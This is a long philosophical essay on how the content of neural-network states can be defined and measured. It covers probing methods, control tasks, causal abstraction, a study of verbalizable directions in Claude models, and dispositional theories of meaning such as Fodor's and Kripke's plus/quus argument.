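The whole pattern of similarities matters. The decoder did much worse when Lässig gave it only the similarities between one neuron and the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. Matching failed completely with only two neurons, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A and so can't distinguish them. Accuracy relative to chance improved steadily as he added neurons. Structural theories would predict roughly these results.

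Lässig converts his results into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − H(I|R,C)/H_max.

H_max is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the network, about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely digits. C is the context the decoder already has. The score is at least 0.12 for ordinary training and 1 for dropout. Like the information version of the engagement measure, it compares an actual amount of information with the largest possible amount. But it is the same whether the network is processing a 3, processing a 7 or switched off, because it measures how well the weights determine a content, not whether that content is active.

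The context C includes a lot, because the method needs reference networks whose neurons already have labels. Without them, it could show that a neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in another, but not that either stands for 3. The search also always returns ten digits, even for a network trained on pictures of clothes. Lässig replies that decoders of this kind discover structure instead of imposing it, and that structure can also supply some of the context. A decoder could distinguish dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on clothes with 99.8% accuracy, and matching worked well between networks with different hidden layers. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might need almost no context. Yet the decoder that distinguished digits from clothes was also trained on networks whose training data were known. The experiments give good evidence that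 the ten output neurons occupy distinctive places in a pattern, but connecting those places to digits requires the labels.

### The same number of bits about different things

By design, the measures in information theory don't depend on what a message is about. Suppose half of the photographs show dogs and, independently, half show boats. A state that distinguishes dogs from everything else then carries 1 bit, and so does a state that distinguishes boats from everything else. Knowing that a state carries 1 bit doesn't tell us which of the two it is. This is a serious objection to using the information version to find out what a state represents.

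Someone could reply, following maxMI, that we should compare how much information a state carries about different things. The dog state carries 1 bit about dogs and none about boats, so it represents dogs. This works when the candidates are as different as dogs and boats, but it helps less with the disjunction problem. Suppose that one photograph in ten shows a dog, one in a hundred shows a horse in poor light, and the state is active for exactly these. It then carries about 0.42 bits about whether the photograph shows a dog, but 0.50 bits about whether it shows a dog or a horse in poor light. If both are candidates, the comparison selects the disjunction, and the state's response to the horse does not count as a mistake. In general, a state carries at least as much information about a content that lists exactly the inputs that activate it as about any other content.

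Heemskerk's theory can exclude the disjunction only through its third restriction, on the ground that the disjunction plays no part in explaining how the system recognises dogs. That may well be true, but then the choice between the two contents rests on the system's function, even though mutual information is higher for the disjunction. Mutual information also cannot distinguish two contents that always occur together, as *cat* and *household pet* might in a collection of photographs. Heemskerk would include such contents together in what he calls a content profile, and he thinks this indeterminacy is harmless unless it prevents us from explaining what the system does.

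Lässig's approach offers a different reply, which is that relations among states can determine a state's content when the amount of information it carries does not. In his networks, the output neurons for 3 and 7 have different places in the pattern of relations, even if 3s and 7s are equally common and both neurons carry the same number of bits. The reply requires a pattern asymmetric enough to rule out other assignments of content, as the case of two neurons shows, and some independent way to name the places in it.

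The most modest reply is to let something else determine the content and use information only to measure how well the state indicates it. If training gave the state the function of indicating dogs, we can divide the 0.42 bits it carries about dogs by the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows one. By this measure, the state removes about 90% of the uncertainty, and the remaining 10% is due to the horses. Errors therefore lower this score, whereas the strength version counted a strong activation on a cow at night in full. But the score is an average, so we can't use it to identify which activations were errors. Like every figure based on mutual information, it would also change if horses in poor light became more common.

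## What can be read out of a state and what the system uses

Mutual information counts all the information a state carries about a property of the input, however hard it is to extract. We can calculate it by hand for four kinds of road image, but a language model's activations are lists of thousands of numbers, and almost every sentence produces a different list. Researchers therefore estimate it with probes. An ideal probe would measure this mutual information, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that nobody can compute it directly.

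What a real probe finds depends on how powerful it is, but defining the top of the scale by a probe with no limits would remove what researchers want to measure. The same problem arises when researchers intervene on a network and allow any way at all of matching its states to the steps of an algorithm.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activations, and adjusts the probe until it predicts the labels from the activations alone. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares on an Othello board as black, white or blank from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of Othello moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, reports an error rate of only 1.7%.

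The simplest probe, a linear one, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of neurons between the activations and these sums, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal.

Accuracy is the most common score, but a score based on probabilities has a closer connection to information. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of q, it costs −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. Let T be the label, R the activations and H_q(T|R) the average cost. No probe can have a lower average cost than one that uses the true probabilities, so

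I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

The probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a higher bound. In one collection of English sentences, the part of speech of a word had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe on BERT's activations reduced that uncertainty to 0.23 bits. By this estimate, the activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or 94% of the entropy.

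### A probe with no limits

These figures come from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. At the time, many researchers preferred simple probes because they feared that a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had encoded. Pimentel and colleagues argued that learning the task and revealing what is encoded are the same thing when the aim is to estimate mutual information, so researchers should use the best probe available.

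They then showed where this leads. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else, and processing can't add information about the input, so

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).

A reversible encoding doesn't lose any information either. If no two sentences produce the same activations, then someone could in principle work out the sentence from the activations, so

I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).

The activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does, and we know this before training any probe.

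The argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences, while a list of real numbers can take uncountably many values, so an exact match is very unlikely. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

A network can satisfy this assumption without having learned anything about grammar. For example, it could give each sentence an arbitrary serial number. An unlimited probe could then look up the number in a complete catalogue, find the sentence and work out which words are verbs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random, untrained weights also almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct, again assuming unlimited precision.

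This is a serious problem for the information version of the engagement measure. If "the bits that could be carried" means the bits an unlimited probe could extract from the input, every reversible layer scores 1, whether it is the first or the last, before or after training. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but not about the network's representations.

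In practice, no one can reach this limit either. For each estimate, the team trained 50 probes and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT can't carry less information about a word's part of speech than fastText, since one can recover the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText list. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The estimates fell short because the probes had too little data to find all the information in BERT's activations. Labelling the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context, and on this task the estimate for BERT was higher in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

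Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study how easy it is to extract the information, although they don't propose a definition of ease.

### Limiting the probe

One way to detect a probe that does the work itself is to give it a task that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and applied it wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, then every "cat" was a past-tense verb. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising the tag for each word. They define

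selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate, and its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn almost any assignment of tags. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

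Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Researchers still use such controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the network encodes the property and low selectivity as inconclusive. The control has to match the shortcut a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from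 early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they must have detected something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

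Control tasks have critics too. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, given that learning words is largely memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's states can't contain anything relevant to a random task. This objection has some force, because the random tag depends only on the word, and the states encode which word it is.

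A second repair builds the limit into the definition of information. Pimentel and colleagues mention one possible exception to their complaint that nobody had made ease of extraction precise, a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues on usable information. It starts from a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones, and defines

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R).

Here H_V(T|R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can achieve given the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible probe, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T|R) is ordinary mutual information.

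Limiting the family allows processing to create usable information. Suppose two switches are each up half the time, independently, and the label says whether they match. Their positions determine the label, so they carry 1 bit about it, but a linear probe on the positions can't do better than guessing and extracts 0 bits. If a network has a hidden neuron that is active exactly when the switches match, a linear probe on that neuron extracts the full bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout, but usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, reflecting the network's processing.

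Choosing V is difficult, but researchers can check whether the choice matters in a particular case. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with a probe that had a hidden layer. The score rose from 0.961 with the linear probe to 0.969 in a transformer, and from 0.804 to 0.852 in Mamba, another type of network. In a different set of networks, the more powerful probe usually did slightly worse. Such a check shows that the conclusion holds after one change of family, but not which family is right.

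### Charging for the probe

We can allow powerful probes but penalize them for their power. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe shortens the message because labels that Bob could predict with it need few bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe.

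In what they call the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. If there are K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label, according to the latest probe),

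where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

Suppose Alice sends 100 labels of two equally common kinds, the first 10 at 1 bit each. If a probe trained on these 10 already gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. With a different network, the probe might still do no better than chance after 10 examples and reach 0.9 only after 50. The next 40 labels would then also take 1 bit each, and the total would be about 58 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs 50 examples to get there instead of 10.

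Voita and Titov applied this code to ELMo, with the same tags and random control task that Hewitt and Liang had used. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make its selectivity negative. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send, and the random ones took 302. On the next layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Either set would have taken about 5,100 kilobits uncompressed. A second code, in which Alice also sends the probe's weights, gave similar results. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, the code lengths were stable but the accuracies were not.

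This is the most convincing of the three repairs for comparing layers or networks, because it doesn't require a sharp line between permitted and forbidden probes. But it measures how hard it is for a new probe to learn to extract a property, whereas the next layer's weights are already trained. A layer might scramble part-of-speech information in a way that the next layer's weights undo exactly. A probe would need thousands of examples to learn to unscramble it, so the code would be long even though the network would use the information easily. A property can also be very easy to extract from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

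### What could be used and what is used

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about which of four conditions make an internal state a representation: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it.

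Each can occur without some of the others. The retina's output contains useful information about which object is in view, but not in a usable format, since the brain has to process it a great deal before the object's identity is easy to read out. A rat in a maze might have information about wall texture in a usable format even though texture doesn't help it find the food. A state might also contain useful information in a usable format without the system ever using it.

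A probe can show that a state carries information. If the probe has limits similar to those of the system's later stages, its results are also evidence about whether the information is in a format those stages can read. Neuroscientists often assume this similarity when they treat a property as represented if a linear probe can read it. No probe can show that the system uses the information, because a probe replaces the later stages and doesn't measure what they do.

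Baker and colleagues don't rank these conceptions, and think different research projects need different ones. But some questions can't be answered by looking at information alone. Baker and colleagues describe a person whose prism glasses flip the visual image, so they reach left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry exactly as much information as anyone else's, and an unlimited probe would read the object's position from them correctly. We can call the states wrong only by considering how the person uses them.

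### Three criteria and a test for each

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, and a probe supplies a test of each.

In Harding's example, BERT judges whether "John danced waltzes across the room" is grammatical. To test whether the activations carry information about nouns and verbs, a researcher trains a probe to tell them apart and compares it with a baseline. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher changes the activations so that the probe can no longer tell nouns from verbs, and checks whether the model judges sentences differently. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads "waltzes" as a verb. If the model then rejects the sentence, as it should if "waltzes" were a verb, it is treating a noun as a verb.

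A test of whether a system uses a state should look for any systematic change in behaviour, not only for worse performance. Yetman imagines someone who navigates with a map of Toronto but lines up its compass rose the wrong way round. This person reliably goes off course and might do better without the map, but they are still using it.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" (ablation means removing something from the activations). If BERT encodes the distinction between nouns and verbs along two directions and a researcher removes only one, BERT's judgments may stay the same because the other direction remains. The title suggests training a new probe after the removal to see whether it can still find the property.

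The test for use also makes sense only if we first decide which kind of probe the property has to be hidden from. To hide a word's part of speech from every possible probe, we would have to alter the activations so much that nobody could work out which word it was. The model's judgments would then surely change, but this wouldn't show that it had been using the part of speech.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

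Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one property to a whole procedure. Researchers propose an algorithm and test whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

In one task that Sutter and colleagues used, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs contain identical objects or neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm labels each pair "same" or "different" and compares the labels. Given two cups, a fork and a spoon, it labels the left pair "same" and the right pair "different", so it answers no. Given a cup, a plate and two forks, it labels the left pair "different". If we replace the first input's left label with this one, the algorithm compares "different" with "different" and answers yes.

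Researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on both inputs, copy the part of the second run's activations that is supposed to hold the left-hand result into the first run, and let that run finish. If the network now outputs yes, its output matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the two outputs match.

The left-hand result might not have its own neurons, so researchers first re-express the activations with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates, then convert back with φ⁻¹. A widely used method by Geiger and colleagues trains φ to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible, but it allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and researchers have found that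 networks encode some properties nonlinearly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, the test excludes almost nothing. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as text and digital images are, and every layer must keep them all distinct. At every layer, each possible output must be producible by some activations. The network must have enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to assign some to every step of the algorithm, and it must perform the task correctly.

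Pimentel and colleagues also needed the second assumption, that the activations identify the input. It allows a sufficiently complicated map to include a table of what the algorithm would have computed for that input at each step. Since for each possible output there are activations that produce it, the map can also convert the swapped coordinates into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map itself then computes the algorithm, just as an unlimited probe works out the grammar itself.

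### Perfect agreement with an untrained network

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, and only for networks that can do the task. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained maps, including for networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. The researchers used four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, and only the two largest learned the task.

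With nonlinear maps, the algorithm agreed perfectly with all four models while their weights were still random. For the largest model, a map with eight layers produced near-perfect agreement throughout training, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only once that model was fully trained. In a small network with random weights for the task with pairs of objects, a nonlinear map achieved over 80% agreement.

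If an untrained network passes the test, passing can't show that a network has learned the algorithm. But the maps had limits. A third algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object to an intermediate step, stayed at about 50% agreement with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their maps, because further experiments suggested that the network did keep track of the first object. More importantly, agreement was low when they tested the sentence task with names that were not in the map's training data, so the map seems to have memorised something about particular names.

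One response is therefore to require that a map work on new kinds of input, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this should play a crucial role. It would exclude the maps that memorised names, but nobody has shown that it would exclude every map that computes the algorithm itself. Another response is to go back to linear maps. Their agreement followed the largest Pythia model's own performance much more closely, so Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust them, though they admit that they can't formally justify this. Linear maps also sometimes achieved agreement higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may compute part of the algorithm too. A third response is to compare the result with a baseline, as Hewitt and Liang did. Arora and colleagues (2024) had already used control tasks with causal abstraction, and an untrained network provides a similar baseline. If a map achieves 100%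 agreement with both a trained network and a random one, we have learned nothing about training.

Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a way to accommodate several descriptions of one network, each suited to a different purpose. On that view, it is unsurprising when two algorithms both fit, since one may describe the process in more detail. But this doesn't justify using an algorithm for completing sentences to describe a network that can't complete them.

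### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published experiments that compare the effects a state is ready to produce with those it actually produces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the neuroscience idea of a global workspace, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

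The researchers looked for directions in activation space that make a model likely to say a certain word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations h at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ.

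The Jacobian lens reads a layer by multiplying its activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Averaging J_ℓ over many contexts matters because a state may lead to a word in one context for reasons peculiar to that context. The lens picks out directions that tend to lead to the word across many contexts, so it measures a disposition. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

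One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" was among the highest-scoring words, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left everything else unchanged, the answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, each with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

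The same exchange, putting China in place of France, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Exchanges of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best when the original word's direction was already strongly active, as it usually was for countries, and worst for number words, whose directions were only weakly active. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model makes more use of directions that are more strongly active. It is not conclusive, because the model may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't pick out.

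Comparing parts of the same state gives the opposite result, with the smaller part affecting the answer more. The researchers used other prompts to find the model's overall representation of an unstated step, such as China, and divided it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

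### Activation without use

The clearest case for taking use into account comes from tests on short passages that never name the language they are written in. Given a Spanish passage, the model might have to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. "Spanish" was among the highest-scoring words about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the Spanish direction with the French one.

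When asked for the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for an author, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a sentence in the middle was in French. The results were similar for eight passages. The direction was active in every task but influenced the answer in only some.

The strength version of the engagement measure would give roughly the same score in all four tasks, as would a log of active features. The experiment suggests that this direction's activity did not cause the model to continue in Spanish, although someone using such a log to explain the model's behaviour might conclude that it did.

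To continue the passage in Spanish, the model must still have used information about the language, presumably from other directions. The experiment shows that this behaviour didn't depend on that one direction, but leaves open whether something else in the model represents the same content.

In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same exchange moved the answer from 46 to 65. A researcher who relied on the lens would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing line length during the first task, even though the model was using that length.

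These results call for caution. The language experiment used eight passages and the line-length experiment eleven, and the researchers studied their own company's models. The lens covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token. The researchers built it from effects on the model's output, and they acknowledge that this guarantees some connection with what the model says, but the results for unspoken steps go well beyond that. An exchange also produces activations that may not occur on any real input, and the network could process them unusually, as Inception-V1 did with synthetic images.

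Even so, the language experiment gives good reason to record whether later processing uses a state, but less reason to count that use as part of engagement. We can measure engagement from a single run. To find out whether the model used the Spanish direction, the researchers had to ask what it would have said if the direction had been different, so a score that included use would depend on counterfactual runs. Use may also come later. Baker and colleagues note that a state can have its effect through memory, and a direction that is unused while a model continues a story might determine its answer to the next question.

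Combining the two figures into one score would also lose information. Suppose one direction is active at 0.9 of its maximum, and exchanging it changes the answer in 10% of trials. Another is active at 0.1 of its maximum, and exchanging it changes the answer in 90% of trials. Multiplying strength by use gives 0.09 for both, although later layers depend far more on the second.

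## Defining content by what a state would do under ideal conditions

Whether a model uses a state depends on what the model would have done if that state had been different. Some philosophers also define content counterfactually, saying that a state represents whatever would activate it under ideal conditions. This definition would give an engagement measure a maximum, because we could compare a state's activity on an actual input with its activity when nothing interferes. But not every ideal is useful. The unlimited probe, for example, found the same information in every reversible layer. We also have to be able to specify the ideal conditions without first deciding what the state represents.

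### Why actual responses leave no room for error

The simplest theory in this family doesn't idealise. In *Naturalizing Content*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian formulates it as the claim that a mental symbol S expresses the property P if it is a law that Ps cause S. This covers what would activate the symbol as well as what already has, which creates the disjunction problem. If a cow at night can activate a horse symbol, the theory implies that the symbol has the content *horse or cow* and that no activation can be a mistake.

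The formula also assigns the wrong content when nobody has made a mistake. Thinking about platypuses might lead someone to think about cows. The formula then assigns the cow symbol the content *cow or thought about platypuses*.

Counting more people's responses doesn't restore the possibility of error. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, discusses the proposal that a response is correct when it agrees with the community's. He replies that if one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people just like that person, and the whole community would then mean *horse or cow* by "horse". Comparing several image classifiers trained on the same photographs would have the same weakness.

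An appeal to ideal conditions is meant to separate the responses that fix content from the rest. Let O be the ideal conditions for a system S and a concept R. The theory needs it to be true that

if O holds, then (S judges that x is R → x is R).

A state means *horse* if only horses would activate it under ideal conditions. If a cow seen at night activates it only because the conditions aren't ideal, that activation is an error. Adam Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, cites Philip Pettit among the philosophers who base correct use on what people are disposed to do under appropriate conditions.

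The ideal conditions, O, must exclude every error, and their description must not mention what the state means or what the system believes, since the theory is supposed to explain those. "Conditions in which the system never mistakes anything for a horse" excludes every error, but we could only write that description if we already knew that the state means *horse*. "Daylight, with the animal five metres away" doesn't mention meaning or belief, but the system might still mistake a mule for a horse in those conditions.

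Fred Dretske proposed that the ideal conditions are those in which the system acquired the symbol. If a child learns "horse" from a parent who points at horses in daylight, the activations during those lessons fix the content, and a later response to a cow is an error. A neural network also has a learning period, which ends at a definite time, when training stops.

But the learner may be disposed to make the mistake from the start. If the parent had pointed at a cow in the dark during the lessons, the cow might have activated the same state, so the learning period excludes cows only because none came along. The parent would presumably have corrected the child, but only because the parent already knew what "horse" means. In a network's training data, the corrections are often labels that people supplied, and some are wrong. Dretske's proposal can explain how a learner acquires a content from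 someone who already has it, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of where content first comes from.

### Fodor's ranking of causes

Fodor objected to any theory that looks for a situation in which only horses could activate the horse state. Many things besides horses can make people think about horses, and those thoughts are still about horses. He proposed ranking the causes by asymmetric dependence instead. The state means *horse* because cows can activate it only because horses can, and not the other way round.

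Philosophers often spell this out with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. According to Fodor, the state means *horse* if some world where only horses activate it is more like ours than any world where cows activate it and horses don't.

One objection is that horses activate the state only by way of patterns of light on the retina, and those patterns would activate it even if no horse had produced them. The state therefore seems to depend most on the patterns, and so to represent them. Fodor replied that, given suitable background beliefs, almost any pattern could make someone think of a horse. There is then no definite list of patterns for the state to depend on, and he denied that an open-ended list could be the content of a simple symbol. This reply may work for people, but it does not carry over easily to an image classifier, which has no background beliefs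 that change from one photograph to the next. The classifier's weights determine exactly which images activate a given unit, so the list of patterns is definite, though enormous.

Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory relies on the kind of situation it was meant to avoid, a world where only horses activate the state. Without such a world, nothing would show that the other causes depended on horses alone rather than on horses combined with something else. The theory therefore needs such a world, and needs it to be the nearest one.

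The theory's most serious problem is with nearness. Boghossian uses an imaginary substance, XYZ, that people would call "water" although it isn't H₂O. Fodor said that "water" means H₂O because a world where we apply the word only to H₂O differs from ours only in that we can tell the two substances apart. A world where we apply it only to XYZ also requires a change in our intentions, since we intend "water" to name whatever kind of stuff our local samples are.

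But the changes may differ in size. Perhaps a tiny change to the nose would make XYZ unmistakable by its smell, while only a large change to our senses would make H₂O unmistakable. The world where "water" applies only to XYZ could then be physically nearer to ours than the world where it applies only to H₂O, and the theory would give the wrong content. Fodor could say that changes of intention count for more than changes to noses, but intentions have content, so he would be using content to explain content.

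This argument succeeds if the theory must measure nearness in purely physical terms, as Fodor's aims require. In a network, an engineer could look for the smallest change in the weights that stops cows from activating a state while horses still do, and compare it with the smallest change that stops horses while cows still do. The first change need not be smaller, even if the state represents horses.

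### Plus and quus

The best-known argument against defining content by dispositions comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an addition problem. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

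x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both functions. Citing a general instruction she once gave herself doesn't help, because the sceptic can interpret its words in an equally odd way. The sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She was disposed to answer 125 all along, which looks like such a fact, but the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for her to have any disposition to add them. Some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them out. Since she has no answer to give for those numbers, her dispositions fit plus and quus equally well.

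She is also disposed to make errors. If she tends to forget to carry, she will say that 68 + 57 is 115, and a theory that reads the function off her answers assigns her a function that gives 115 for 68 and 57. Requiring her to be rested and undisturbed would not exclude all such answers because, as Kripke points out, someone can forget to carry even when well rested and in pleasant surroundings.

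In 2020, Jared Warren replied to the problem of error by proposing that someone means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Normal situations are those where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. "Stably" means that the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she does more problems. If she makes 5 errors in her first 100 sums, 8 in her first 1,000 and 10 in her first 10,000, her answers fit this pattern. The theory therefore doesn't need conditions in which error is impossible.

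The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could have this disposition and mean a quus-like function, in which case her sums would be reliable mistakes. It argues that excluding every such function would require the description of normal situations to include that she means addition. This objection seems too quick for numbers she can handle. Warren proposes that meaning addition consists in having the disposition, so he would deny that anyone could have it and mean something else. The objection is much stronger for numbers she cannot handle, because she has no disposition to produce their sums.

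### Which idealisations are allowed

A dispositionalist can idealise further and say that, with enough extra brain matter and a long enough life, the woman would answer with the sum of any two numbers. Kripke replied that nobody knows what would happen to such a person, who might go insane or start answering by a quus-like rule. We can exclude these outcomes by supposing that she would use her new powers to carry out her present intentions. But that assumes she intends to add, which is what the sceptic asked us to show.

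Fodor thought Kripke demanded too much knowledge. No one can say everything that would be true if molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, yet we know that an ideal gas would halve in volume if its pressure doubled at a constant temperature. In 1989 Boghossian agreed, and concluded that Kripke had to show why the idealisation about brains wasn't allowed. This seems right about the argument as Kripke gave it, because our not knowing what an enlarged mind would answer doesn't show that there is no truth about it.

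In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) gives a better reason to reject the idealisation. It is absurd to work out what a Volkswagen Golf is disposed to do in a race with a Bentley by asking what would happen if the Golf were as powerful as a Ferrari. He made the same point in 1989 with a tortoise, which would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster. Resting the woman and giving her a quiet room changes only her circumstances, but giving her a brain that could hold any number changes her powers, so what she would then say isn't evidence of what she is disposed to say now.

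Claims about dispositions are empty without some limit on which conditions count. Otherwise, any tortoise would be disposed to overtake any hare, and a unit that never responds to horses would be disposed to respond to them because it would do so with different weights.

Simon Blackburn tried to avoid the problem by comparing people with ordinary objects. His example is a glass, which is disposed to break in endlessly many places, including on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone could get it there. Boghossian answers that the glass would break there with the same physical characteristics it has on Earth, while a person would need new powers to take in the larger numbers.

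The line between circumstances and powers is less clear for a language model. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so some numbers are too long for it. Engineers can sometimes raise this limit without changing the weights, and it is hard to say whether this changes the model's circumstances or its powers. But even with a higher limit, the sceptic can define a version of quus that differs from plus beyond it.

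### A wire that breaks after 57 pulses

C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed separating the rule a person follows from the person's capacity to take in numbers. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, has a tape that holds data and a table of rules for processing it. The table determines which function the machine computes, and a short tape only limits the size of the problems it can handle. If some part of the brain worked like the table, it would be ready to add numbers of any size, even those too large for the rest of the brain to supply.

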